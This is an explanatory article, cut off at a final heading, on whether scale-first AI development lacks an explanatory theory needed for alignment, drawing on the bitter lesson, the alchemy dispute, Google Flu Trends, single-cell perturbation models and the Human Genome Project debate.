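# Does scaling AI first leave alignment without an explanatory theory?

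## What does it mean to scale AI first and explain it later?

Scale-first empiricism is the practice of building artificial intelligence (AI) by enlarging models, data and computing power and measuring the results, without first having a hypothesis about the mechanism. Most prominent AI systems of the 2020s, including the large language models behind chatbots, were built in roughly this way. The practice has produced very capable systems but not, so far, an explanatory theory of them, meaning an account of why a system behaves as it does that can also be used to predict its behavior in conditions nobody has yet observed. Some researchers regard this gap as a nuisance that will disappear with time. Others think it is dangerous because of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations outside its training.

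People can often predict something before they can explain it. Harbour towns, for example, had tide tables centuries before Isaac Newton traced the tides to the gravity of the Moon and the Sun in 1687. Anyone who records the time of high water at one quay for long enough can predict the next one there. But the record is no help at another harbour, and predictions based on it may be wrong even at the same quay after engineers build a barrage across the estuary. Much of the dispute about AI is similarly about how far people can rely on observed patterns without a theory that explains them.

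### How developers make a large model

Nearly all of these systems are built on neural networks. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest language models have a trillion or more parameters. To train a network, developers choose the four ingredients that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*: an architecture (which arithmetic steps, in what order), a body of data, a task and a learning rule.

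The task comes down to a single number, the loss, which training reduces. For a language model the loss is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gave it one chance in two scores about 0.7 at that point; a model that gave it one chance in a hundred scores about 4.6. The learning rule works out, for every parameter, whether a nudge up or down would lower the loss, and moves each one slightly in the better direction. In symbols:

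θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is all the parameters together, L is the loss, ∇L is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter), and η is the learning rate (the size of the step). The parameters start as random numbers, and the computer repeats the step a very large number of times.

Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, runs this procedure over an enormous collection of text for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards the model's good answers and the learning rule makes similar answers more likely. The score may come from people's preferences, or from an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs.

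Developers never write down what the model should contain about grammar, chemistry, or when to flatter a user. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Simon and colleagues stress that nothing about the process is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value. The obstacle is complexity, which makes even a complete record hard to turn into an explanation.

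### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scaling first is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation far outperform methods that encode human knowledge. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to put human understanding of the game into code. Some twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-made methods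 that searched images for edges or "generalized cylinders".

Sutton finds the same sequence in all these cases. Researchers build what they know into a system, which helps in the short term and is satisfying to do. Then progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. Eventually somebody breaks through with the opposite approach, using much more computation for search and learning. This happens because the price of computation keeps falling, so massively more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers in these cases measured success by performance, such as games won or words recognised. The cases are therefore good evidence about how to build a capable system, but not about whether anybody could explain the systems that succeeded.

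In the essay's second lesson, Sutton says that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. This is advice about how to build AI, but if he is right about minds, there may be no short account of what a trained network contains.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) is a recent example of this practice. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model with a trillion parameters. It found that human-designed rules were unnecessary, that the large model learned much faster and performed much better than smaller ones, and that learning fell into two phases. The learning method was simple, but spreading a trillion parameters over many machines still takes a great deal of sophisticated engineering.

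Sutton doubts that language models are a clear example of the lesson. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the point in a 2025 interview (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*), Sutton replied that such models do use massive computation but are also a way of putting in "lots of human knowledge". He predicted that systems learning from their own experience would overtake them. So scale-first empiricism, as developers now practise it, still relies on human knowledge, but that knowledge comes from the data and nobody has to state it as a hypothesis.

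### The alchemy dispute

The same run of success had already drawn a complaint from within the field in December 2017, about fifteen months before Sutton's essay. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won the "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy", a growing stock of tricks that work well but that nobody properly understands. One theorist took the word fairly mildly in a blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018). Alchemists made practical discoveries too, and the theorist uses the same comparison when teaching cryptography as it stood before Claude Shannon and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman.

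Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that working devices have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane among others, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and don't take up a complicated one until it has practical importance. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. Neural networks come with no guarantee that training will converge on a good solution, because their loss is not convex (shaped like a single bowl), which is the case where mathematicians can prove convergence. By his account, researchers therefore dropped neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with proofs, although the networks already worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under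 a street light because the light is better there.

The two camps were closer than the insult made them look. A few days after the talk, Rahimi and Recht (2017) clarified in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by rigour they chiefly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, whereas the field had come to equate empiricism with beating benchmarks (standard scored tests). They gave an example of what such experiments might clear up. Practitioners adjust their architectures until the standard learning rule can fit them, with the odd result that a better optimiser, one that reduces training error faster, can make the model perform worse on new data. Rahimi and Recht also withdrew part of one example from the talk, because an alarming failure it showed came from a software bug that had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1 and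 made the program divide by zero.

LeCun agreed with Rahimi and Recht that better understanding was needed. But they consider "because it worked" a justification of last resort, whereas he thought it was a perfectly good reason to continue while researchers work out the theory.

### How much hypothesis the practice contains

Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes how AI research is done in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for the Routledge volume *Philosophy of Rigour*. The chapter distinguishes confirmatory research, which sets out to test a prediction, from exploratory research, which starts from a reproducible baseline and tries variations. Work in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) is mostly exploratory. This account describes what developers do more fully than "alchemy" or "trial and error".

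Scaling first still involves hypotheses. The choice of architecture is a guess, and even Sutton grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image and so relies on the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears. Developers also train a series of modest models, plot the final loss against size, data and computation, and extend the curve to a larger model they have not yet trained. These curves are called scaling laws, and Nguyen notes that the regularities hold across many orders of magnitude. Developers have some theory to draw on too. Mathematicians have studied networks of infinite width, which are simpler to analyse, and their results predict how the best learning rate should change as a real model grows.

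These hypotheses concern the final loss or the right value for a setting, and hardly ever what the model will come to do or how it will do it internally. A modern tide table combines theory and measurement in a similar way. Astronomy supplies the periods of the tidal cycles, and years of gauge readings at each port show how strong each cycle is there.

### Predicting, controlling and two ways of explaining

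A person who complains that nobody understands neural networks may mean that we lack any of four things: prediction, control, mechanistic explanation or explanation by general law. Tides in a harbour illustrate the differences. A tide table predicts the time and height of high water next Tuesday. A lock gate gives control, because its keeper can keep ships afloat at low tide without knowing what causes the tides. Even an accurate tide table doesn't provide this control. A mechanistic explanation names a system's parts, what each does and how together they produce the behaviour. For example, a funnel-shaped estuary piles up the incoming water and a sandbar delays it, so dredging the bar should make high water arrive earlier. An explanation by general law shows that the harbour's tides follow from a principle that holds everywhere. Gravity acts on every coast, and, as Nguyen remarks, the gravity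 at the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in its orbit. But the law of gravity alone isn't enough to calculate the depth at a particular quay.

All four have counterparts in AI. Developers use scaling laws to predict a model's loss, and reinforcement learning, filters and written instructions to control its behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for mechanisms, explaining a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Simon and colleagues want general laws and propose a mathematical theory of training called learning mechanics. They liken interpretability to biology and their own project to physics. Success at one task does not bring success at the others. A developer can train a model out of a bad habit without finding out what caused it, and can forecast a model's loss without knowing which skills the model will have at that loss.

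Either kind of explanation helps people predict what a system would do if conditions changed. Nguyen mentions image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily against grass than on a beach. A record of accuracy on ordinary photographs would have been a good guide only while the photographs stayed ordinary. Someone who knew that the network relied on the grass could have predicted the failure without testing any beach photographs. This problem is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it.

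### Three kinds of rigour

Nguyen approaches the same question through three standards that a field applies to its own work. Conceptual rigour means being clear about terms such as "intelligence" and "understanding", which researchers use according to different criteria. Epistemic rigour turns results into scientific knowledge, and Nguyen divides it into reproducibility, predictability and explainability. Operational rigour is the ability to build systems that reliably meet a performance standard, through benchmarks, monitoring and safety procedures.

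Nguyen's central claim is that deep learning has put the operational kind first. In aeronautics, testing checks that an aircraft behaves as a well-understood theory requires, whereas in deep learning, testing "substitutes for" prior understanding. Nguyen offers two reasons why AI could advance this way when other fields could not. The first is that the score that measures a system is also the target for improving it, so developers can improve a system without a theory, whereas a doctor cannot use patients as benchmark runs. The second is that the field builds what it studies, and each generation of models brings new abilities and new failures before researchers have finished explaining the previous one.

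Other fields, such as medicine and neuroscience, also work with incomplete understanding and are not called alchemy. Nguyen thinks deep learning is worse off because researchers often cannot tell whether to look for the cause of a behaviour in single neurons, interactions between layers, the training procedure or the data. He does not regard the imbalance as inevitable, because programmers could trace every operation in older symbolic AI, which followed explicit rules, though those systems broke down outside constrained settings. Nguyen argues from the field's history and does not measure the imbalance, but his account fits what practitioners on both sides of the alchemy dispute reported.

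Nguyen's order of priority reverses for alignment. Progress towards general intelligence may need little more than good targets and enough computation, but alignment also concerns what a system must not do. For highly capable systems, alignment depends on knowing whether they keep to the intended objectives outside their training conditions, which benchmark scores do not show.

### The worry as an argument

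Put as numbered steps, the worry runs:

1. AI systems became capable without an explanatory theory of why they behave as they do.
2. Alignment concerns conditions that developers have not tested.
3. Predicting behaviour in untested conditions requires an explanation, by mechanism or by general law; a record of past behaviour is not enough.
4. So scaling first leaves alignment exposed, because developers cannot say in advance where their systems will stop doing what they intend.

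Few people dispute the first premise as a description of the present. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, call current understanding "primitive" and concede that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice. But they disagree with anyone who thinks this is permanent, and they accept that safety is one reason to want a theory. If a theory is on its way, the conclusion describes a temporary stage, and the practical question is whether the theory will be developed before the systems that need it.

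The second premise is hard to deny, since alignment by definition includes behavior outside training. But a defender of experiment can still dispute how much it matters. Broader tests and close monitoring of systems in use reduce the range of situations that nobody has observed, and the remaining ones may be similar enough to those tested for the results to carry over.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. LeCun's history of inventions is evidence against it if people could rely on telescopes and aeroplanes before they had the theory, although LeCun was defending inventions that work and did not discuss alignment. Scaling laws are also evidence against it, at least in its unqualified form, because they extrapolate a long way without an agreed explanation. Nguyen takes the other side and wants enough understanding to anticipate misaligned objectives. Rahimi and Recht do not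 fit neatly on either side, because the experiments they asked for were meant to produce explanations.

Sutton's remark about irredeemable complexity is a problem for everyone here. Nguyen grants that a network's computations may have no short description that a human could follow. If so, nobody can give the full explanation that the third premise requires, and those who hold the premise would have to accept a less complete one or conclude that nobody can safely rely on such systems in new conditions.

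## Can enough data replace theory?

The third premise of the worry is that a record of past behaviour is not enough to predict what a system will do in untested conditions. *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), an essay in the technology magazine *Wired*, made the boldest case against this premise before deep learning took over AI. It argued that very large collections of data had made the scientific method obsolete. Hardly anybody defends the essay as it stands, but developers who scale first rely on a milder version of its idea, and the replies to the essay help show how far data can go without a theory.

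### Anderson's argument

Anderson's argument starts from the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Newton's mechanics fails at the scale of atoms, quantum mechanics is presumably flawed too, and the dominant and recessive genes of school biology simplify heredity even more than Newton simplified motion. Anderson argued that scientists settled for such models because they had no choice. Two quantities may rise and fall together by coincidence, so scientists learn not to trust a correlation until they know the mechanism behind it. But with petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), statistical algorithms can find patterns nobody had guessed. Anderson concluded that "correlation is enough" and that science can advance without mechanistic explanation.

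His main example was Google, which ranked web pages by the links leading to them without asking why one page was better than another. It also translated between languages by comparing large bodies of text, without "knowing" either language. His best scientific example was the geneticist Craig Venter, who began sequencing the DNA in samples of seawater in 2003 and in samples of air in 2005. Venter found thousands of unknown species but could say almost nothing about them, because he had only stretches of DNA that matched nothing in the database.

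Anderson was right about much of this. Even Calude and Longo (2016), among his severest critics, point out in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses by about 1200, much as harbour towns predicted their tides. Translation also went the way he expected, since programs that learn from text displaced hand-written grammars, as statistical models had done in speech recognition. The reason for a pattern may not matter if the next case will be like the previous ones.

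Google's ranking also shows how a pattern can stop being useful. Links indicated quality because people linked to pages they thought worth reading. Once site owners learned that links raised a page in the results, they began buying and swapping links, and the number of links became a poorer guide to quality.

### Was the method free of theory?

In one of the first replies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected in 2009 that finding patterns is only part of science, which also looks for explanations of them. Particle physics supports his view. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva produces about 15 petabytes of data a year, and physicists found the Higgs boson in that data in 2012 because they knew from theory which decay products to look for. But Pigliucci's objection won't trouble an engineer who only wants correct predictions, whether or not the work counts as science. The definition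 of a theory is also looser than it may appear. *Big data need big theory too*, an article critical of "blind data gathering", lists four conditions for an acceptable theory: a mathematical model, precise links between its terms and measurements, successful predictions of future data and a statistical analysis of the fit. None of these explicitly requires a mechanism, and a trained network might come close to meeting all four.

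A more damaging reply is that the algorithms contain assumptions of their own. Anderson had credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with saying that one can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig called this "a silly statement" that he had never made, and reported that Anderson later told him, "I was going for a reaction." Norvig gives the example of a coin that has come up heads 513 times in 1,000 throws. Anyone who puts the chance of heads on the next throw at about 51 per cent is assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect the result. A spelling corrector that learns from data likewise assumes that small typing errors are more common than large ones. Venter's method also needed assumptions, because classifying an unfamiliar stretch of DNA as a new species requires a model of how much genomes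 vary within and between species.

The no-free-lunch theorems in the mathematics of learning generalise this point. If every possible world is equally likely, no learning method does better than any other on cases it has not seen. Suppose a method has seen the digits 0101010101 and must predict the next one. As many possible continuations begin with 1 as with 0, so a preference for 0 has to come from an assumption about which sequences are likely. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) uses these theorems to argue against the "theory-free ideal", the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input.

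Andrews contrasts two cases from biology. The first is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its designers supplied it with related sequences from other species, because parts of a protein that change together in evolution often touch in the folded shape. They also wrote a loss function that penalised physically impossible bonds. The second is a popular way of displaying gene activity, in which researchers reduce measurements of thousands of genes to a flat, coloured map and look for clusters. Its users recommend it as free of human bias. When the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it on a shape they already knew, the map obscured the shape and showed false groupings.

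Two chosen cases cannot prove a general rule, but together with the theorems they refute the idea that people can learn from data without any assumptions. They are weaker evidence that a predictor needs an explanatory theory. Andrews counts any knowledge or conception of the subject as "theory", and in that sense every neural network contains some. AlphaFold's designers built knowledge into the program and it predicts shapes accurately, but it does not explain how the chain of amino acids folds. Anderson was wrong to think that nobody needs assumptions, but assumptions much weaker than an explanation may still be enough for prediction.

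### Patterns that come from size alone

Calude and Longo, a computer scientist and a mathematician, dispute the claim that more data makes patterns more trustworthy. They rely on Ramsey theory, which studies how large a collection must be before some kind of order is unavoidable. The string 01100110 contains no three identical digits that are equally spaced. But adding a 0 at the end puts zeros in places 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 instead puts ones in places 3, 6 and 9. All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain three such digits. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to any number of symbols and any length of pattern, provided the string is long enough, and Ramsey's theorem does the same for relations between items in a database. These regularities would appear even if the database had been filled at random.

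Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious. That conclusion is weaker than their theorems, because it relies on the fact that almost all long strings are random, in the sense that no program can shorten them much. They calculate that the chance that a random string of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6 per cent is below 1 in 10⁸². But compression programs shorten ordinary files by about that much, so ordinary files are not typical strings. The proof shows that any large database must contain meaningless patterns, but not what share of the patterns found in a particular database are meaningless.

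Testing many variables can produce thousands of false correlations. Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 unrelated variables, which form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. The researcher tests each pair at the usual 5 per cent significance level, which accepts a correlation if chance alone would produce one at least as strong in no more than 5 per cent of samples. About 24,975 pairs will pass by chance.

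More data can make this better or worse, depending on the kind. If the researcher measures the same 1,000 variables on more people, the number of flukes stays at about 25,000, but they become weaker. With 100 people, a correlation must reach about 0.2 to pass. With a million people, 0.002 is enough, and a correlation that small is hardly worth acting on. If the researcher instead measures ten times as many variables, the number of pairs and the number of flukes both rise a hundredfold. Anderson's petabytes of data usually grew in both people and variables.

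### What fresh data cure

Pairs that pass by chance rarely pass again in a second, independent sample. Suppose 100 of the pairs are truly related strongly enough to pass every time, and the researcher keeps only the pairs that pass in each new sample.

| Samples passed | Flukes left (about) | Real pairs left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,970 | 100 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1,250 | 100 | 7% |
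| 3 | 62 | 100 | 62% |
| 4 | 3 | 100 | 97% |

A stricter threshold in the first sample has much the same effect, and geneticists who search the whole genome use a very strict one. The equivalent in machine learning is a held-out test, in which developers set some data aside during training and score the finished model on them. A model that has only memorised coincidences will do badly on this test. Held-out tests are the main reason machine learning was not overwhelmed by the kind of flukes that Calude and Longo describe.

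Correlations can't show what causes what. *The End of Theory?*, a reply to Anderson on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a correlation between eating spinach and having strong muscles. Perhaps spinach builds muscle, or perhaps people in poor health, who tend to be weak, dislike spinach, which may even be bad for them. The correlation is real, so a prediction that spinach eaters will be strong would pass any test on held-out data from the same population, but advice to eat more spinach could still do harm.

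Canali and Ratti consider the work of the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch the most rigorous case that more data can support claims about causes. Pietsch distinguishes between counting repeated instances and comparing cases in which circumstances vary. If a data set is rich enough to contain two groups who differ only in how much spinach they eat, a difference in their muscles is evidence about the effect of spinach. This works if the data include every other circumstance that matters, and somebody has to judge whether they do.

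It is often easier to find causes by intervening. Calude and Longo mention tenth-century Chinese doctors who noticed that a mild smallpox infection seemed to prevent a severe one. Doctors later confirmed this by inoculating large numbers of people, many centuries before anybody knew about microbes. So experiments can reveal causes without a theory of the mechanism, which supports the view that experiments will be enough for AI. But this knowledge came from inoculating people, and more observations alone might not have provided it.

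### Google Flu Trends

The standard example of what can go wrong is Google Flu Trends, which launched in November 2008, a few months after Anderson's essay. It estimated current flu levels in the United States from people's Google searches. Google's researchers had compared about 50 million common search terms with official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that together followed the figures best. They had no prior hypothesis about which terms to expect. The estimates correlated with the official figures at 0.97 on 2007–08 data left out of the fitting, and were available a week or two sooner.

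The system then missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in the spring of 2009, which came outside the usual flu season. Google revised it, and it began to overestimate flu cases instead. David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, the estimates were more than double the official figure. A simple projection from weeks-old official figures would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

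Lazer and colleagues suggested two main causes. One was that, with 50 million terms and only 1,152 data points to fit, many terms were bound to match the flu by coincidence. Google's researchers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, for example, because its season also falls in winter. The system was therefore partly detecting winter, which would explain why it missed an outbreak in spring. The other probable cause was a change to Google's search engine. In 2011 and 2012 Google began to suggest related searches and offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, so people searched for flu-related terms more often even when flu had not increased. Google never published the 45 terms, and outsiders could not work out how much each cause contributed.

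Flu Trends had scored very well on held-out data. More years of data, especially from outbreaks outside winter, might have removed its spurious correlation with basketball searches, but past searches could not have revealed the effect of search suggestions that Google had not yet introduced, which is a case of distribution shift. Someone who understood why people search for flu could have predicted that the suggestions would inflate the estimates. Lazer and colleagues proposed a repair that needed no such theory. They combined Flu Trends with the slightly out-of-date official figures, and the result was more accurate than either alone. Frequent checks against correct figures can make up for a missing explanation if those figures are available soon enough and the errors in the meantime are tolerable.

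### Deep learning and the cell

A modern version of Anderson's claim involves large neural networks trained on biological data. Different types of cells use the same genes to different degrees, and biologists call a gene's level of activity its expression. Single-cell foundation models learn from the gene expression of millions of cells, much as language models learn from text. Their developers hope the models will learn how genes affect one another and so predict the results of experiments that nobody has done. Biologists can test such predictions by turning one or two genes up or down with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, and measuring how the expression of thousands of other genes changes. They call this a perturbation, and it is the kind of intervention whose effects the spinach correlation could not predict.

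Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with some deliberately crude predictors. In one experiment they used data on human cancer cells in which biologists had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the other 62 pairs. The crude predictor simply added up the separate effects:

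ŷ = y(A) + y(B) − y(0)

Here y(A) and y(B) are the log expression levels after changing gene A or gene B alone, and y(0) is the level in untreated cells. All the deep-learning models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

Some pairs of genes interact, which means that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones and tested whether the models could find them. None did better than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline gets some interactions right because a common kind is buffering, where two changes together do less than their sum. The models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, where two changes together do more than their sum, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

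For genes that were not perturbed in the training data, none of the deep-learning models consistently beat the average of the training perturbations. The best predictor was a linear model trained on perturbations in another type of cell. Training on atlases, which are huge collections of measurements from unperturbed cells, worked only slightly better than using random numbers. In these tests, data from interventions improved predictions about new interventions more than a large amount of observational data did.

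Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, but used only four data sets, all from cancer cells. *Systema* covered ten data sets and also found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods. However, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that foundation models do better on some measures in several newer benchmarks, and says "the jury is still out".

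The choice of measure matters because most genes have much the same activity in every cell. In *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation*, Aksu and Vingron (2026) report that their model's predictions for unseen cell types had a correlation of 0.85 with actual gene expression. Once they subtracted each gene's average across cell types, the correlation fell to 0.40. A model can get most of the first score by learning which genes are generally active, whereas the second measures how well it predicts differences between cell types. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) reports a similar result for perturbations: all the models tested came close to the overall expression after a perturbation but predicted the change itself only modestly well.

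### Predicting an effect and knowing its cause

Some deep-learning models now beat the simple baselines. Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*, built a network that represents how each gene's activity raises or lowers that of the others until the cell settles into a new state. They tested it on unseen pairs of genes in two data sets. It was better than nearly every rival at reproducing the whole spread of cells in roughly 80 per cent or more of cases, though a corrected version of the additive rule did about as well on one of the data sets. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) describes another network that beats several simple methods, and attributes its success to the assumptions its designers built in. Both networks learned from perturbations, so neither result supports the idea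 that a large enough atlas is sufficient. *Virtual cells*, another review from 2026, reports that greater scale does not consistently improve predictions outside the training conditions.

Even a correct prediction of an intervention may leave its mechanism open. Suppose gene A activates gene B, and B activates C. An experimenter who turns up A will see C rise, and a model may predict this perfectly without containing any information about B. It will then be wrong about what happens when somebody turns up A and blocks B. In the linear version of the model that Lorch and colleagues analyse, the settled state is

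μ = −A⁻¹(b + c)

where the matrix A (not the gene) holds the direct effects of genes on one another, b is a constant and c is the push that the experimenter gives. An experiment measures μ, in which direct effects have already passed along every chain of genes, and the inverse of the matrix mixes them together. Lorch and colleagues prove that one can recover the direct effects exactly if the system is linear, the experimenter perturbs it in at least as many independent ways as there are genes, and both the initial push on every gene and the settled state are known. Real cells are not linear, and in practice the initial push has to come from the trained model, so for a living cell the method gives an approximation.

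Existing models do badly at the reverse task, identifying which perturbation produced an observed change. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that three models designed to predict the effects of perturbations performed close to chance at this task in unseen cell types. This may be because they learned which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) compared links between genes inferred from the internals of scGPT, a well-known foundation model, with four sets of CRISPR experiments. Only one correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

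None of this proves that building in biological theory would fix the problem. In *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) argue that the decisive comparison is between a model constrained by known biochemical rules and an otherwise identical model without that constraint. Benchmark rankings so far depend on how researchers split the data and which measure they use. Lorch and colleagues' network also differs from its rivals in more than its causal structure. For example, it separates measurement noise from real variation between cells, which may account for part of its lead.

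## Did sequencing the human genome bring understanding?

Craig Venter, whose seawater samples gave Anderson his best scientific example, had earlier led one side of the race to read the human genome, the complete sequence of human DNA, which is about three billion chemical letters long. His company, Celera Genomics, competed with the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international programme that ran from 1990 to 2003. Both announced a first draft in June 2000. By then, biologists had argued for more than a decade about whether collecting data on this scale, with no particular hypothesis to test, would help them understand anything.

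### The case for sequencing everything

Renato Dulbecco, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on viruses that cause tumours, made the first widely read argument for the project in *A Turning Point in Cancer Research* (1986). By studying such viruses, which have only a few genes, researchers had identified oncogenes, genes that can push a healthy cell towards cancer. They knew much less about progression, the slow series of changes that makes a tumour malignant.

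Dulbecco saw two ways to find the genes responsible for cancer progression. Researchers could hunt for them piecemeal, or they could sequence the whole genome of one species and use it to work out which genes are active in which cells. He preferred the second approach, and he favored the human genome because the genetic control of cancer seemed to differ between species. He thought the main task might take five years if sequencing became fifty times faster. The results might even lead to a general cure if progression had common features in all cancers.

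Other backers made broader promises. *Sequences and Consequences of the Human Genome* (1989), an editorial in *Science*, put the project's cost at $3 billion over 15 years. James Wyngaarden, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, predicted in Time's *The Gene Hunt* that the project would "open new avenues for therapy". When the draft genome was finished, the White House hoped for "a new era of molecular medicine".

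Many molecular biologists opposed the plan. They worked in small laboratories, each following its leader's hunches, and feared that a big central project would take their money. They also doubted that it would explain much. Robert Weinberg, who had helped to isolate the first human oncogene, warned in *The Case Against Gene Sequencing* in 1987 that "we may understand less about ourselves at the end of this project" than at the beginning. Martin Rechsteiner, quoted in Ratti and Stoeger's *Large-Scale Biology*, called it "mediocre science" and "little more than a massive data collecting effort".

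### Data without a hypothesis

In *Hypothesis-Limited Research*, an editorial in *Genome Research*, Goodman (1999) proposed collecting data first and finding uses for them later, because machines could now produce some kinds of data so cheaply. When every measurement was expensive, a clever experiment was the cheapest way to answer a question. Once measurements cost little, pooling them might be more efficient than having many laboratories repeat one another's work. But Goodman worried more about what scientists miss when they look only for what they expect. He credited unexpected patterns in data for both Darwin's theory of evolution and Barbara McClintock's discovery that pieces of DNA can move around the genome.

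*Unlimited Hypothesis Research* (2000), a reply from the Montreal Genome Centre, pointed out that these discoveries were testable hypotheses and that scientists had tested them. The genome project also had a purpose from the start, since its planners knew some of the uses in advance. Cheap data can be worthless if nobody has thought about controls. For example, a researcher who collects biopsies from patients may be unable to go back later for the healthy tissue needed for comparison.

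Goodman accepted much of this in a response printed with the reply. He agreed that scientists should keep testing hypotheses, and said the editorial had argued only that they should not limit themselves to data that test one. The two sides then disagreed mainly about how much money to spend on each kind of work.

### Weinberg against Golub

Ten years after the draft sequence, *Nature* asked two cancer researchers to argue opposite sides of this question. In *Hypotheses first* (2010), Weinberg, who had long been a critic, conceded that the genome project had succeeded as a resource, because tens of thousands of research programmes had benefited from it. He objected to the large projects that followed. He argued that half a century of testing hypotheses had kept producing new ideas about cancer, while sequencing tumours had so far produced several new cancer genes, such as BRAF and IDH1, and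 a general measure of how unstable tumour genomes are. Researchers still did not agree on how many mutations are needed to make a human tumour. Weinberg also thought that the elaborate wiring diagrams of cell signals known as "hairballs" had explained little about why cells behave as they do. He asked whether one large project was worth the loss of 20 or 30 small ones.

Weinberg acknowledged that his evidence was mixed. Measurements of gene activity had shown that some cancers doctors treated as one disease were several diseases, with different mechanisms and responses to treatment. He also expected each insight to cost less as the price of the technology fell. The price of sequencing a genome did fall, from as much as $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in 2016.

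Todd Golub, in "Data first", replied that surveys of tumour genomes had led to breakthroughs that hypothesis-driven work could not have reached. He argued that without comprehensive data it would be "difficult to distinguish signal from noise". For example, sequencing projects found mutations in the gene IDH1 in 12 per cent of glioblastomas, a type of brain cancer. A laboratory with samples from three patients would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing such a mutation more than once, while a project with 200 tumours would expect to see it 24 times. In "Hypotheses or data first", the ecologist Karl Cottenie took Golub's phrase as a concession, remarking that nobody can say what counts as "signal" without a hypothesis.

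*The value of cancer genomics* (2010), a blog post replying to Weinberg, gave more examples. Sequencing had revealed the mutation behind a rare ovarian cancer and shown that some genes that readily cause cancer in the laboratory rarely do so in patients. The second result is a test of hypotheses like Weinberg's that a small laboratory could not easily have carried out.

Ratti (2015), in *The Context of Discovery of Data-Driven Biology*, concludes that data-driven biologists and traditional molecular biologists reason in much the same way, but that the former value generality and the latter value depth. This would explain why Weinberg and Golub disagreed about the value of discovering IDH1. Golub's side had found a gene that mattered in many patients, while Weinberg wanted to know how tumours develop.

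### Brenner's inverse problem

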